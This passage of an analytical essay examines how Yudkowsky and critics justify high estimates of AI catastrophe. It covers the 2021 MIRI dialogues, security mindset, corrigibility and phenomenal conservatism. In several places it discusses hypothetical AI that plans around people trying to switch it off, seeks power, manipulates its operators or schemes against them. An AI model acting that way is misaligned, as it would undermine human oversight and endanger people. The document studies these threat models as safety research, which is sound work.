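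| Independent impression | Adjusting for what other people think | No |

People may have a causal model that they can't put into words, and Yudkowsky's published debates of 2021 depended partly on this kind of understanding. But until they state the model, nobody else can check whether the conclusion follows from its parts, and two people can't find the part they disagree about. Yudkowsky had claimed both abilities as advantages of causal reasoning over reference classes.

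An independent impression can be worth having even if it is probably wrong. Nanda imagines ten good researchers who all believe different things. Someone taking all their opinions into account should give each a 10% chance of being right, but will get more done by picking one researcher and fully adopting their view. This is a good way to choose what to work on, but it would be a bad way to arrive at a p(doom), because the adopted view still has only a 10% chance of being right.

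The reasons the researcher can state support only about 40%, but her independent impression is 80%. When she says "my inside view is 80%", her colleague may think she has a causal model that yields 80%. She could avoid the misunderstanding by giving him both numbers, and she could add a third for what she believes after allowing for people who know as much as she does and disagree. Readers who see a published p(doom) without a label can't tell which of the three it is.

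An independent impression may still depend heavily on other people. Nanda gives a fairly detailed account of why advanced AI could be dangerous, then lists the parts he was still taking on trust, including that such AI will arrive and that it will come from deep learning, the method behind today's models. He could make that list because he had written his reasoning down. The researcher can list what she takes on trust in the reasons behind her 40%, but not in the sense that takes her to 80%.

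## Claims of understanding that could not be passed on in the 2021 MIRI dialogues

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several long sessions trying to explain to another researcher why he thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone. He said his reasons were very hard to convey because his conclusion rests on a kind of understanding that he can use but doesn't know how to teach. The full record of the sessions is public.

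The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the conversations as chat logs, which it calls "deliberately highly unedited and raw". Yudkowsky talked mainly with Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer who worked on AI governance and forecasting at OpenAI. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated. Others joined later, including the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. The speakers typed live, so a single phrase is weak evidence of a speaker's considered view. On 14 September, when Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed AI capability gains, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected advanced AI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars. Two months later he called this incautious and suggested "would very tentatively guess" instead.

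### Expected utility and "consequentialism"

An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each possible outcome a value, weights that value by the probability that an action will lead to it, and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a courier values an on-time delivery at 10 and a late one at 2. A road with a 90% chance of being on time scores 9.2 and one with a 70% chance scores 7.6, so he takes the first. People whose preferences can't be described this way can lose money for nothing. Someone who would pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for the apple ends up with the same apple and three pence less.

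Yudkowsky calls a system consequentialist if it searches through possible actions for ones that bring about a particular result. (In ethics the word means something else.) A cat is a modest example, since it finds whatever movements will catch the mouse. He thinks the search itself is dangerous once it is strong enough, because a plan that reaches a hard goal in a complicated world must get around obstacles, and people who want to switch the machine off are one more obstacle. Soares compared such a plan to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target through fog and mirrors. We would want the laser to correct for every obstacle except those that humans put in its way, and he thinks this is an unnatural thing to ask.

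In his first conversation with Yudkowsky, on 5 September, Ngo suggested that an AI might become superhuman at mathematics or alignment research well before it had large goals of its own. He cited GPT-3, a language model that could do some reasoning without pursuing much of anything. Yudkowsky answered that a system trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He thought hard scientific work and taking over the world have about as much in common, and that people who don't see what the two share will think it easy to get one without the other.

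### Homework that nobody could set

Ngo suggested examining what the tasks share. Yudkowsky said he hadn't had much luck explaining that to anyone. He compared his listeners to students in a story by the physicist Richard Feynman, who had learned that "a medium with an index" polarises the light it reflects but didn't realise that this applied to sunlight on water. Yudkowsky had needed several examples himself. Human intelligence and natural selection were not enough, and he saw the general pattern only when he wrote a time-travel story in which events had to arrange themselves so that the traveller would go back and cause them.

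In the capability gains session, Yudkowsky told Ngo that grasping utility as he does would take "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". He suggested that one possible set would be to work out, a few dozen times, how to extract money from agents whose choices seem to break the rules of expected utility. Later he said that people in effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, typically had no experience of finding an unexpected pattern and then applying it correctly to cases that look nothing like the first ones. He said that much of his own knowledge came from using such generalisations, before he ever tried to argue for it, so "trying to convey the real source of the knowledge feels doomed".

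If the arguments came after the knowledge, refuting one of them might not change his mind much, and accepting all of them might not make a reader as confident as he is. The hypothetical researcher whose stated reasons support 40% but whose credence is 80% is in the same position.

Yudkowsky did manage to teach Ngo at least some of what he found so hard to pass on. In their second session, they considered a planner that takes a hypothetical situation and a goal, and only writes down a plan. Yudkowsky granted that this might be noticeably safer. He then asked Ngo to imagine giving the same planner the real situation. Its plans would now be dangerous even though nothing inside it had changed, so he argued that the danger must come from the planning and not from some extra wish to act. Ngo said they were getting closer to the same page. He still thought designers might train a system to spend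 nearly all its effort on the task and hardly any on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan, but this was a specific disagreement, and a single well-chosen example had produced it within minutes.

### The dispute over advance predictions

Ngo also wanted external evidence that the idea was good. In the capability gains session, he asked Yudkowsky what successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory.

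Yudkowsky gave the Apollo programme as an example. Natural selection trained our ancestors to run around the savannah, and the same kind of creature went to the Moon. Ngo said he was asking for predictions, so Yudkowsky turned to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy sex. A sceptic dismisses this prediction as common sense, but Yudkowsky argued that if the theory were false, organisms might just as well have wanted to roll down hills. He thought that Ngo, like the sceptic, was overlooking the main evidence because it was so familiar.

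Ngo replied that evolutionary theory has also produced novel predictions, and that many people have misapplied it. He said people easily overestimate how much the known data favour a theory that fits them very well, and he thought falsifiable predictions were about the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky answered that we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, and have already seen what both did. He argued that anyone who declines to reason from them will rely on some other theory without admitting it. He added that good political forecasters often manage without any clearly stated theory.

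Yudkowsky is right that old evidence can count, because Bayes' rule gives the same result whether a fact was discovered before or after the theory was proposed. But a fact favours a theory only if it is less likely under rival theories that somebody holds, and nobody thinks that evolution produces creatures with random wants. Ngo's rival view was that humans seek power because of the particular way they evolved, and that AI trained differently may not. The Moon landings are no more surprising on Ngo's view than on Yudkowsky's, so they barely change the odds between the two.

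Ngo and Yudkowsky continued their discussion in public comments. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* starts from those comments. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was treating probability theory as if it were Newtonian gravity. Newton's theory led astronomers to Neptune, but people don't expect arithmetic to make that kind of prediction. In his view, the proper question about an abstraction is how we know that some real thing fits it, and he said a full explanation would take a series of essays he had no time to write. Ngo said he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense, "Because you have the abstraction in your head, and I don't". To him, a "prediction of consequentialism" sounded like the investor George Soros announcing a prediction of his theory of reflexivity. Ngo would have preferred a complete explanation and had asked for impressive predictions as a backup.

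Ngo wasn't demanding precision for its own sake. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he told Filan that we have only a rough concept of general intelligence, and that the industrial revolution began before anyone had a precise concept of energy. However, the early engineers did have working engines.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, defended Yudkowsky. He said that he too relied heavily on recognising which theories will generalise, that many people don't see the pattern, and that he knew no quick way to show it to them. He recommended studying physics and economics and then looking for unfamiliar uses of their ideas.

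Wentworth also gave a prediction. Bacteria can often turn one substance into another and back, and doing both at once would waste energy. Utility theory extends this to the whole cell and predicts that every substance can be assigned a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Wentworth had seen no data on this. If biologists found an exception, he expected them to discover a benefit they had overlooked, and he said that finding none would count heavily against the theory. Ngo called the example very useful and wanted more like it.

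Success here would show that evolved cells use resources coherently, but it would fall far short of showing that trained AI systems will scheme against their operators. Wentworth treated coherent use of resources and consequentialism as different things and wasn't sure Yudkowsky would agree, which suggests that two people can both feel they see the deep pattern while seeing different ones.

### "Deep knowledge"

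Adam Shimi, also an alignment researcher, went through Yudkowsky's older writing to work out what kind of understanding he was claiming. Shimi calls it deep knowledge and describes it as a highly compressed causal explanation of which hypotheses tend to turn out right. Someone who has it can rederive much of what they know from a few principles. They can also reject whole classes of proposals without examining each one, as a physicist can dismiss a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part.

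On this reading, deep knowledge is much better at showing what won't work than at predicting what will happen. That would explain why Yudkowsky was more willing to reject other people's proposals than to offer forecasts. It would not satisfy Christiano, who said that Yudkowsky must be making some kind of prediction if he thought history would surprise his opponents.

One commenter told Shimi that the whole case reduces to "trust me", because Yudkowsky says that nobody can understand until they have done the homework, that he has done it, and that he can't say what it is. Even if all of this is true, the commenter argued, a listener can move toward Yudkowsky's view only as far as his general intelligence and past successes warrant. Shimi answered that a listener could check the principle, though it would take a lot of work, by identifying the successful theories it is supposed to compress,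 seeing whether they follow from it, and then seeing whether it rules out anything substantial in a new field.

Yudkowsky's favourite example of such reasoning is Einstein, who he says found general relativity largely by thinking about what physical laws are like. Another reply to Shimi pointed out that Einstein spent over a year on a mistaken approach, and that he abandoned it partly because his calculations did not match Mercury's orbit. Shimi conceded that Yudkowsky probably overstated the case, but thought Einstein must still have narrowed the possibilities enormously before he checked any numbers. That seems fair, but alignment theorists are in a worse position than Einstein because they have no comparable observation to correct their mistakes.

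The comparison with perpetual motion also implies a stronger claim than Yudkowsky makes. Thermodynamics applies to every possible engine, including those nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky, however, told Ngo that there is "very very little which my model of intelligence rules out". He thinks a safe superintelligence is possible in principle, but that people will fail to build one because they must get certain dangerous things right on the first try.

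A different commenter argued that someone with a good intellectual record, who seems to understand a mechanism that others miss, should trust his intuitions and assume he is not a crackpot. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky should, but asked what outside observers should believe if they don't have time to acquire those intuitions. If they accept a deep theory of AI on trust, they will also have to accept theories that connect AI with capitalism or symbolic logic, whose supporters feel just as sure.

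### Four claims in one

Yudkowsky's position combines claims that could be true or false separately:

- An AI powerful enough to save or destroy the world will plan in the way he calls consequentialist.
- He really understands this kind of planning, and doesn't just feel that he does.
- People who are less worried lack that understanding.
- The understanding supports a very high probability of catastrophe.

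Of Yudkowsky's claims, the one about how powerful AI will plan has the most support from people who disagree with him. Before his own session, Shah wrote out Yudkowsky's argument in four steps. First, companies will keep improving AI until it can produce plans that change the world. Second, such plans require forecasting consequences and finding ways around obstacles. Third, training selects for this ability without settling which goals it will serve, and most goals give a system reasons to survive and gain power. Fourth, nobody has proposed a method that avoids this outcome. Yudkowsky corrected some of the wording, including the suggestion that this was his main argument, since he had tailored it to Ngo's questions. Shah said he was in "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger, but he disagreed about how it would arrive. He expected AI's shallow rules of thumb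 to deepen gradually, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

Whether Yudkowsky has the understanding is harder to judge, but understanding a principle is not enough to make a forecast. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he focused on AI that improves its own design, but deep learning then produced rapid progress without such self-improvement. In the capability gains session, he told Ngo that his 2008 argument had been correct but about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that the argument had depended on an unstated assumption that nothing else would make its subject irrelevant, and Yudkowsky agreed. Estimating p(doom) also requires knowing which principle will decide the outcome, which is a separate skill. Yudkowsky's wider forecasting record, including a later bet with Christiano, is also evidence of whether he has this skill.

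Shah doesn't fit the claim that people are less worried because they don't understand consequentialism. He could restate the argument and agreed with its central idea, but was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Both of them could examine his reasons, which were that partial safety measures might hold for long enough, an AI's goals might turn out good enough without much effort, and people might agree not to do the riskiest things. These reasons may all be wrong, but someone who understands consequentialism could still hold them.

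In a later session, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether learning more would move people in a predictable direction. Yudkowsky thought that any detailed knowledge of how intelligence works would make certain hopeful comparisons with human biology look worse. Ngo said that learning more had moved him the other way. He used to find it fairly compelling that AI would take off quickly because humans had, but after studying the details, he thought that part of the human rise came from a sharp cultural shift that wouldn't recur when people train AI. Earlier, Ngo had pointed out that people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky had agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would expect any creature that sees to hear as well.

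Under probability theory, a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. The researcher's colleague says 40%. If he sees an even chance that doing the homework would rightly take him to 80%, and otherwise expects to stay at 40%, he should say 60% now. Yudkowsky says he makes jumps like this, and complains that others insist on learning things the hard way. But if the colleague sees only a one-in-five chance of reaching 80%, and otherwise expects to find the idea weaker than it sounded and drop to 30%, he should stay at 40%. Being told that the homework would change their minds therefore gives people a reason to update only if they already think it would probably teach them something true.

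The probability depends on much besides the concept. Ngo asked how likely it was that we would be saved by a "miracle", Yudkowsky's term for a favourable surprise that his model doesn't predict. Yudkowsky said he didn't find numbers especially helpful there and probably wouldn't publish one. When Ngo asked whether it was more or less than 10%, he answered "Less". Since he thought survival would require such a surprise, his answer implies a p(doom) above 90%.

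Yudkowsky explained that the figure was low largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of a miracle. This is a judgment about institutions, and he defended it with ordinary evidence that people could follow without special preparation. American regulators had stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests, and he expected governments to handle AI no better. Ngo replied that many governments had also imposed lockdowns of unprecedented severity, which Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't predicted.

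### Three reasons for saying less

Yudkowsky gave different reasons at different times for not explaining himself fully, and they call for different responses.

| Reason | What Yudkowsky reported | What a listener can do |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot say it" | He doesn't know which exercises would teach the concept | Try some exercises, or test his skill by its results |
| "I have said it and you did not follow" | Readers of his essays picked up a general spirit of reasoning but missed the principles | Restate the argument and ask him to correct it |
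| "I should not say it" | He won't publish ideas about how to build advanced AI | Ask him to show a trusted person, or to seal a dated prediction |

Shah was able to restate the argument fairly well. His summary and Yudkowsky's corrections fit on a few pages, and they narrow what remains unexplained mainly to why an AI able to do useful alignment research would already be dangerous. Yudkowsky compared asking for a safe version of such an AI to asking for "nonwet water". That comparison may settle the matter for someone who has his concept, but for anyone else it repeats the conclusion.

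Secrecy, which belongs to Collins's relational kind, is a different problem. In the later session, Yudkowsky told Ngo that revealing a true theory about the capabilities of advanced AI does the world a disservice, because it may help someone build such AI, while an argument based on a false theory is unsound. This is a respectable reason for silence, but he would have the same reason if his private theory were mistaken and he didn't know it. A sealed prediction would help listeners judge whether the theory was right, though only after the event. When Ngo asked what he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about the abilities AI would have before it became fully general, Yudkowsky said that none especially came to mind and that he couldn't usually learn such things from his model.

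The reasons for not explaining a claim can also overlap. Yudkowsky said he had learned how much there was to explain when he worked with the researcher Ajeya Cotra to convey his intuitions, and that this made him reluctant to go through it again in a chat. A listener who is told "I can't explain this" can't easily tell how much is due to the limits of language, a lack of time or secrecy.

### What the 2025 book put into words

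Yudkowsky and Soares set out their case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), mostly without the vocabulary of expected utility. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what a system will end up wanting. They compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, after which humans invented sweeteners with almost no energy. They conclude that a superintelligent AI with strange wants would have both reason and the ability to take the resources people need, and that its makers would not get a second attempt.

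A reader can dispute this argument step by step, and critics did. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that the book relies on evolution as an argument when it serves better as an illustration. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, thought its case needs a sudden leap in AI's abilities, an assumption the book does little to defend. The book left these critics unconvinced on much the same questions that had stalled the 2021 dialogues, namely what human evolution shows about AI and whether dangerous planning will arrive gradually or abruptly.

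The title also states a conditional, while a p(doom) must account for the chance that someone builds superintelligence. A reader who is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone if built, but gives governments a 50% chance of preventing anyone from building it, would have a p(doom) of about 48%.

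## Security mindset as a claimed tacit skill

Yudkowsky also connects his pessimism with "security mindset", a term from computer security for the habit of looking at a system and seeing how someone could make it fail. He thinks alignment needs the same habit, and that most people who lack it would struggle to learn it. His appeal to security mindset is easier to examine than his claim to "deep knowledge", because people in computer security regularly find out who has the skill.

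### Ants by post

Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card to send to the manufacturer, which would post ants to the address written on it. The friend was surprised that ants could be sent by post. Schneier, a security specialist, was more interested that the company would send them to anyone he named. He says engineers think about how to make things work, while security people can't help noticing how someone could make them fail.

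Schneier believes it is far easier to teach someone cryptography than to teach them the security mindset. But he also says anyone can practise it, and he was following a University of Washington course that tried to teach it by having students write security reviews of everyday things such as traffic lights.

Several readers replied that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader answered that engineers mostly consider failures nobody intends, such as a flood under a building, whereas security people consider an intelligent opponent looking for the weak point.

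### Fewer assumptions

Yudkowsky split the skill into two parts in a pair of fictional dialogues. In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security professional called Coral explains it to Amber, a philanthropist. Many programmers imagine attacks and block each one, which Coral calls ordinary paranoia. Fewer ask which of their own assumptions might be wrong, and then redesign the system so that it no longer depends on them.

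Coral's example is a computer that checks passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will read the password file, so he encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Coral objects that the computer can still recover the passwords, so an intruder might get it to do that. Hiding more keys won't help much. If an intruder had an independent 10% chance of finding each of seven keys, he would find all seven once in ten million tries, but a single flaw may expose them all. Coral would store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can compare with what a user types but can't turn back into the password. The passwords' safety would then no longer depend on keeping the file secret.

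Coral calls the skill "not entirely effable" and says she knows of no manual for acquiring it. When Amber asks how to train it, Coral suggests that she write down why she believes a system is safe and keep rewriting until only neutral facts remain, though Coral thinks this probably won't work. "Nobody can guess the password" might become the claims that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as hard to guess as the results of 50 coin tosses) and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. If both are true, the chance of a correct guess is less than one in a thousand.

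A colleague with no security mindset could check that calculation. Coral may be unable to explain how she thought of hashing the passwords, but she can explain why it works. The researcher who says 80% should likewise be able to point to the flaw in a particular alignment proposal once she has found it, however she found it. But her forecast is largely about proposals that nobody has written yet, and she can't do this for those.

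### How the skill enters p(doom)

In the second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, isn't worried about people cheating the drones, because he doesn't intend to program them to give money away. Coral has never met him, but she judges the project hopeless from Amber's account of what he said.

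Coral illustrates this with odds of a million to one against success. If good advice made Topaz's odds five times better, they would still be 200,000 to one against. The same improvement would raise another project's chance of success from 15% to 47%. If AI companies resemble Topaz, much more safety work could leave p(doom) almost unchanged. Coral used her security mindset to judge Topaz's initial odds.

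Coral also doubts that Amber could find a better person to run the project. The investor Paul Graham argues that people with good taste in design can recognise it in others, but most heads of large companies can't, so they hire someone who only acts like a good designer. Coral thinks the same happens with security. She also says that intelligence doesn't guarantee the skill, because the internet would be far safer if it did.

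Yudkowsky (2022) makes similar claims about alignment in his own voice. *AGI Ruin* lists 43 points about why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He says he worked these problems out unprompted, using an ability that is opaque to him and that he can't train into others, though it "probably relates to 'security mindset'". In his view, a reader would need "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch" to be his peer, not just agree with the list, and he says nobody else has shown that ability. He also says that he can immediately see that every existing plan for survival fails, and that funders of alignment research can't tell good work from bad without his help.

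The resulting argument for a high p(doom) has four premises: some people have a real skill at seeing how systems fail, they can't fully explain it, it works on AI alignment as well as on computers, and the forecaster has it. If all four are true and the forecaster sees that every alignment proposal will fail, other people have reason to expect failure even if they can't see it themselves.

### What computer security can establish

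Security researchers can prove their skill to people who don't share it. A customer who can't tell a strong cipher from a weak one can still see that somebody has read the message. Researchers who report a flaw often supply a proof of concept, a working demonstration that is much harder to dismiss than a written warning. Coral herself says that if an amateur layered twenty of his own codes, an intern at the US National Security Agency would break them in an afternoon.

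This weakens the claim that people without the skill can't judge who has it. They may not be able to tell from listening to someone talk, but they can look at the systems that person has broken. Coral even suggests that Amber find a project leader whom Schneier vouches for. Amber can follow this advice only because she has some way of knowing that Schneier is worth asking.

It is also plausible that the skill is partly tacit, since people who can break systems often can't teach others to do it. There is less evidence for a separate, deeper skill that most programmers with ordinary paranoia lack. Yudkowsky says this division is his own, and when Amber objects that it looks like a difference of degree, Coral concedes that real categories are often fuzzy. The deeper skill is also harder to demonstrate. Breaking a system proves that it was insecure, but a system may be unbroken only because no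 good enough attacker has tried.

One reader challenged Coral's pessimism with the example of PayPal, whose founders did not expect fraud to be a problem and succeeded largely because they learned to fight it. But PayPal could survive its early losses and learn from them. Yudkowsky expects no second attempt with powerful AI, so the example shows only that people can manage without the deeper skill if they can recover from their mistakes.

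### Whether it carries over to alignment

Quintin Pope, who is far more optimistic about alignment than Yudkowsky, rejects the comparison between alignment and computer security. He argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that if security mindset were useful in many fields, many more people would have practice with it. This argument is weak, because statistical reasoning is useful almost everywhere and still feels unnatural to most people.

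His evidence from machine learning is stronger. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. They can also add together the changes from separate training runs to get a model that is good at several tasks, or double a model's size without adjusting anything else, and the result often works. Similar changes would break a cipher or destroy a rocket. Someone who learned from ciphers how easily systems break may therefore expect neural networks to be more fragile than they are. However, these examples show that models keep their abilities when people alter them, not that training gives models the aims their developers wanted.

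Pope's main objection is that training has no opponent. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will switch to the ones that get through. If a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, nothing in training searches for the other 1%. Pope grants that an AI with bad values would be an opponent, but he says this future possibility doesn't make present research adversarial. He adds that a security mindset would be a terrible approach to raising children with good values.

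Even without an opponent, a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time might not be reliable enough. If a hundred developers each used it once, and their failures were independent, there would be a 63% chance of at least one AI with bad values. But this is ordinary arithmetic and requires no special insight.

A commenter replied to Pope that security differs from other software work because the system is "thinking back", and that an AI is a system that thinks. Pope answered that the laws governing training do not think back. The commenter agreed, but described training as a search for any program that scores well. On this view, most ways of setting up the search will produce an AI with the wrong aims, and people need a security mindset to choose one of the few that won't.

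The two were now disagreeing about how often training produces bad aims, which can't be settled by experience in computer security. A habit of distrusting every training setup will be valuable if most setups produce bad aims, but will mostly produce false alarms if few do. A forecaster therefore needs other evidence about AI before she can tell whether her security mindset is a good guide to it.

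### How to tell who has it

Amber asks Coral how she knows she isn't overrating herself. Coral doesn't offer a test. She warns that underconfident people may neglect a real talent, and says that anyone who can feel the difference between deep and shallow security ideas should try to produce some deep ones. This is good advice for a student, but someone without the talent could have the same feeling.

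Yudkowsky's suggestion that writing the list unprompted shows ability has a similar weakness, because people can identify a problem unprompted and still be wrong about it. As Pope points out, learning theorists once had good theoretical reasons to expect that very large neural networks would memorise their training data and fail on anything new. They identified this problem themselves, but the failure they predicted didn't happen.

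The lack of an earlier list also does not show that nobody else could have written one. People who found the arguments weak had no reason to compile them, and others may have found them strong but thought they were already in print. One commenter on *AGI Ruin* agreed that it contained little unpublished material and thought it was valuable mainly for collecting everything in one short document. Yudkowsky allows that someone else may have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up clearly.

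After a reader claimed, in the most popular comment on the list, that many others could have written a similar list, Yudkowsky held a contest in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022). He invited readers to list principles of corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, before he published his own list of about 2,000 words. He said he didn't really believe in such tests, because he would fail many that other people built around things they found easy.

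One reader wrote a list of 15 principles in about 40 minutes, which a reply called the best so far. Another reader objected to the principle that the AI should ultimately want not to exist, because such an AI might destroy the world to make sure nobody could recreate it. Christiano expected the outcome to be "a question of taste" and thought such a list was the wrong way to approach the problem anyway. The contest showed that other people could write lists quickly, but it had no test of which list was good, whereas a cipher can be shown to be bad by breaking it.

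Yudkowsky has sometimes made judgments that others could check. In an argument with Christiano, he assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for training AI to produce images, must have been too unreliable to work on the first try. Pope notes that their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said they worked within a day. One wrong guess doesn't establish a track record, but this one was about how hard it is to get a new technical idea working, and Yudkowsky's pessimism depends heavily on judgments of that kind.

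A better test, borrowing from computer security, would be to train a set of small models, build a hidden flaw into some of them, and ask people with and without the supposed mindset to predict from the designs alone which ones will misbehave and how. Yudkowsky could reply that the test leaves out the hardest cases, because he expects many alignment problems to appear only in AI that is too powerful to experiment on safely.

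Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that readers would expect Yudkowsky and Soares's book to be full of evidence for the claim in its title, and that it isn't. These critics work for an AI company and have an interest in the answer. But their complaint is especially strong against a claim of special skill, because people who can't inspect the reasoning can judge it only by its results.

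### What the mindset leaves out

Under Shimi's post on deep knowledge, a commenter argued that the danger from AI is a matter of basic security. The commenter reasoned that anyone could take down any website if the reward were large enough, and that humanity has far more weak points than a website. Shimi replied that security mindset can't establish that powerful AI will exist, just as it can't establish that hackers will read passwords from people's minds unless someone first gives a reason to think mind-reading is possible.

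The commenter then reduced the matter to whether people can always stop an AI after releasing it, and whether they can make the first unstoppable one do what they want. The commenter said that people without a security mindset assume an AI will do what humans want because humans built it. Shimi thought this left out the actual reasons for concern. These include that most goals give an AI reasons to gain power (a point in Shah's summary), that nobody knows how to specify exactly what people want, and that an AI may understand what people want without caring about it.

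Shimi thinks these arguments justify bringing a security mindset to AI, "Not the other way around". He adds that Yudkowsky had wanted to build advanced AI himself until he came across them. If Shimi is right, the case for alarm begins with arguments that anyone can examine, and the tacit skill is used later, to judge whether a proposed solution will work.

Even there, finding a way for something to fail is different from knowing how likely it is to fail. Schneier says that security professionals can't walk into a shop without noticing how they might steal from it, yet most shops stay in business. A shopkeeper would get a better estimate of next year's stock losses from last year's accounts than from a list of ways to steal.

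The mindset also involves avoiding dependence on such estimates. Yudkowsky recalls discussing how to measure an AI's rate of improvement, in case it made a breakthrough while running overnight. The other person thought it unlikely that an AI would gain power so fast. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess, and that the designers should make the system stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, so that it would be safe however fast it improved.

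Applied to AI as a whole, this way of thinking supports a demand for better designs more directly than it supports a probability of 80% over 40%. In a related point, the LessWrong post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares could have openly told their book's readers that their confidence draws on "technical intuitions we developed during our own research", and that it makes sense for readers not to share it. The post adds that readers don't need that much confidence to conclude that building superintelligence now would be reckless. The 40% that the researcher can already defend would be more than enough to support that conclusion.

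## Whether a strong intuition is itself evidence

The researcher could stop claiming any special skill and say only that catastrophe strikes her as very likely when she considers where AI is heading. According to phenomenal conservatism, a theory of justification, people may trust how things strike them until they find a reason not to. This is the most direct defence of intuition, because it doesn't require her to have a track record or to know how her intuition works.

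### Huemer's principle

The philosopher Michael Huemer, the theory's main defender, states its central principle in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007): if something seems true to a person and she has no reason to doubt it, she thereby has at least some justification for believing it. For example, someone who sees a squirrel outside her window has some justification for believing it is there without first establishing that her eyes work.

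Huemer uses "seems" broadly. It can seem to someone that there is a squirrel outside, that she had cake for lunch, or that nothing can be completely blue and completely red at once. He calls the last of these an intuition. He later added "at least some" to the 2001 version of his principle because a weak and wavering impression can't fully justify a belief.

A seeming is different from a belief. A straight stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Intuitions can persist in the same way. It seems obvious that for any description there is a set of exactly the things that fit it, even to people who know that this leads to contradictions.

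A seeming is also different from a wish or a guess. Someone may be inclined to believe that he will go to heaven only because he wants to. Moretti's *Phenomenal Conservatism* contrasts 1 + 1 = 2, which feels true as soon as we think of it, with the conjecture that 854 − 77 = 777. The second equation is also correct, but someone can work it out and believe it even if it never feels true.

Hunches are harder to classify. People with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess reliably what is there. Some defenders of phenomenal conservatism think that weak seemings guide these guesses. Smithies, in *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism*, replies that a hunch may incline someone toward an answer, but it doesn't present the answer the way sight presents a tree. He accepts the principle for perception but doubts that anything outside perception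 and perceptual memory is a seeming. The philosopher Timothy Williamson likewise says that when he looks for an intellectual seeming in himself, he finds only an inclination to believe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) distinguishes the intuitions philosophers rely on, such as that a square can't have five sides, from a nurse's immediate judgment that a baby has sepsis and a parent's feeling that their child is innocent of a crime. The researcher's feeling about AI is much closer to the nurse's or the parent's. Someone could therefore accept Huemer's principle for intuitions like the one about squares and still doubt that it applies to forecasts.

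### Two ways to lose the justification

Phenomenal conservatism doesn't protect an intuition from contrary evidence. Huemer's Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Phenomenal Conservatism* describes two kinds of defeater, or reason that removes justification. One kind, a rebutting defeater, is evidence that the belief is false. For example, if a stick looks bent but feels straight, how it feels is evidence against the belief that it is bent.

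An undercutting defeater is evidence that the source of a belief is unreliable. Suppose an object looks red, and you then learn that a red light is shining on it. A white object would look much the same under that light, so you can no longer tell the object's colour by looking. The light is not evidence that the object is some other colour, though, since red things also look red under red light.

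These defeaters would affect the researcher's probability differently. If she learned that her worried colleagues would have been just as likely to give her the same feeling in a safe world, the factor of six that takes her from 40% to 80% would fall to one, and she would return to 40%. To go below 40%, she would need evidence against catastrophe itself, such as an alignment method that demonstrably works on very powerful AI.

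### The self-defeat argument

Huemer argues that nobody can justifiably reject his principle:

1. Almost all our beliefs rest on how things seem to us, apart from cases such as wishful thinking and blind faith.
2. A belief is justified only if it rests on something that can justify it.
3. So if seemings can't justify beliefs, almost none of our beliefs are justified.
4. Those unjustified beliefs include the belief that seemings can't justify anything, because people who hold it do so on the basis of how things seem to them.

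He illustrates the second step with Henry, who knows excellent arguments for evolution but stubbornly refuses to accept them. Henry then comes to believe in evolution because his tarot reader tells him to. He has had good reasons all along, but his belief is unjustified because it doesn't rest on them.

The philosopher Laurence BonJour replies that only some seemings need to justify beliefs. In his view, introspection and intuition can justify beliefs directly, but sensory experience can't. If any such restricted view is right, Huemer's principle is false, but many beliefs are still justified, possibly including the belief that the principle is false.

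Huemer answers that the critic must find a difference between seemings that both matters to justification and affects what people believe. BonJour says an intuition must present its content as necessarily true. Huemer objects that people believe 1 + 2 = 3 because it seems true, and would believe it even if they had no concept of necessity. BonJour also requires reasonably careful thought. Huemer agrees that careless intuitions are usually worth little, but says this is only because we have learned that carelessness leads to mistakes.

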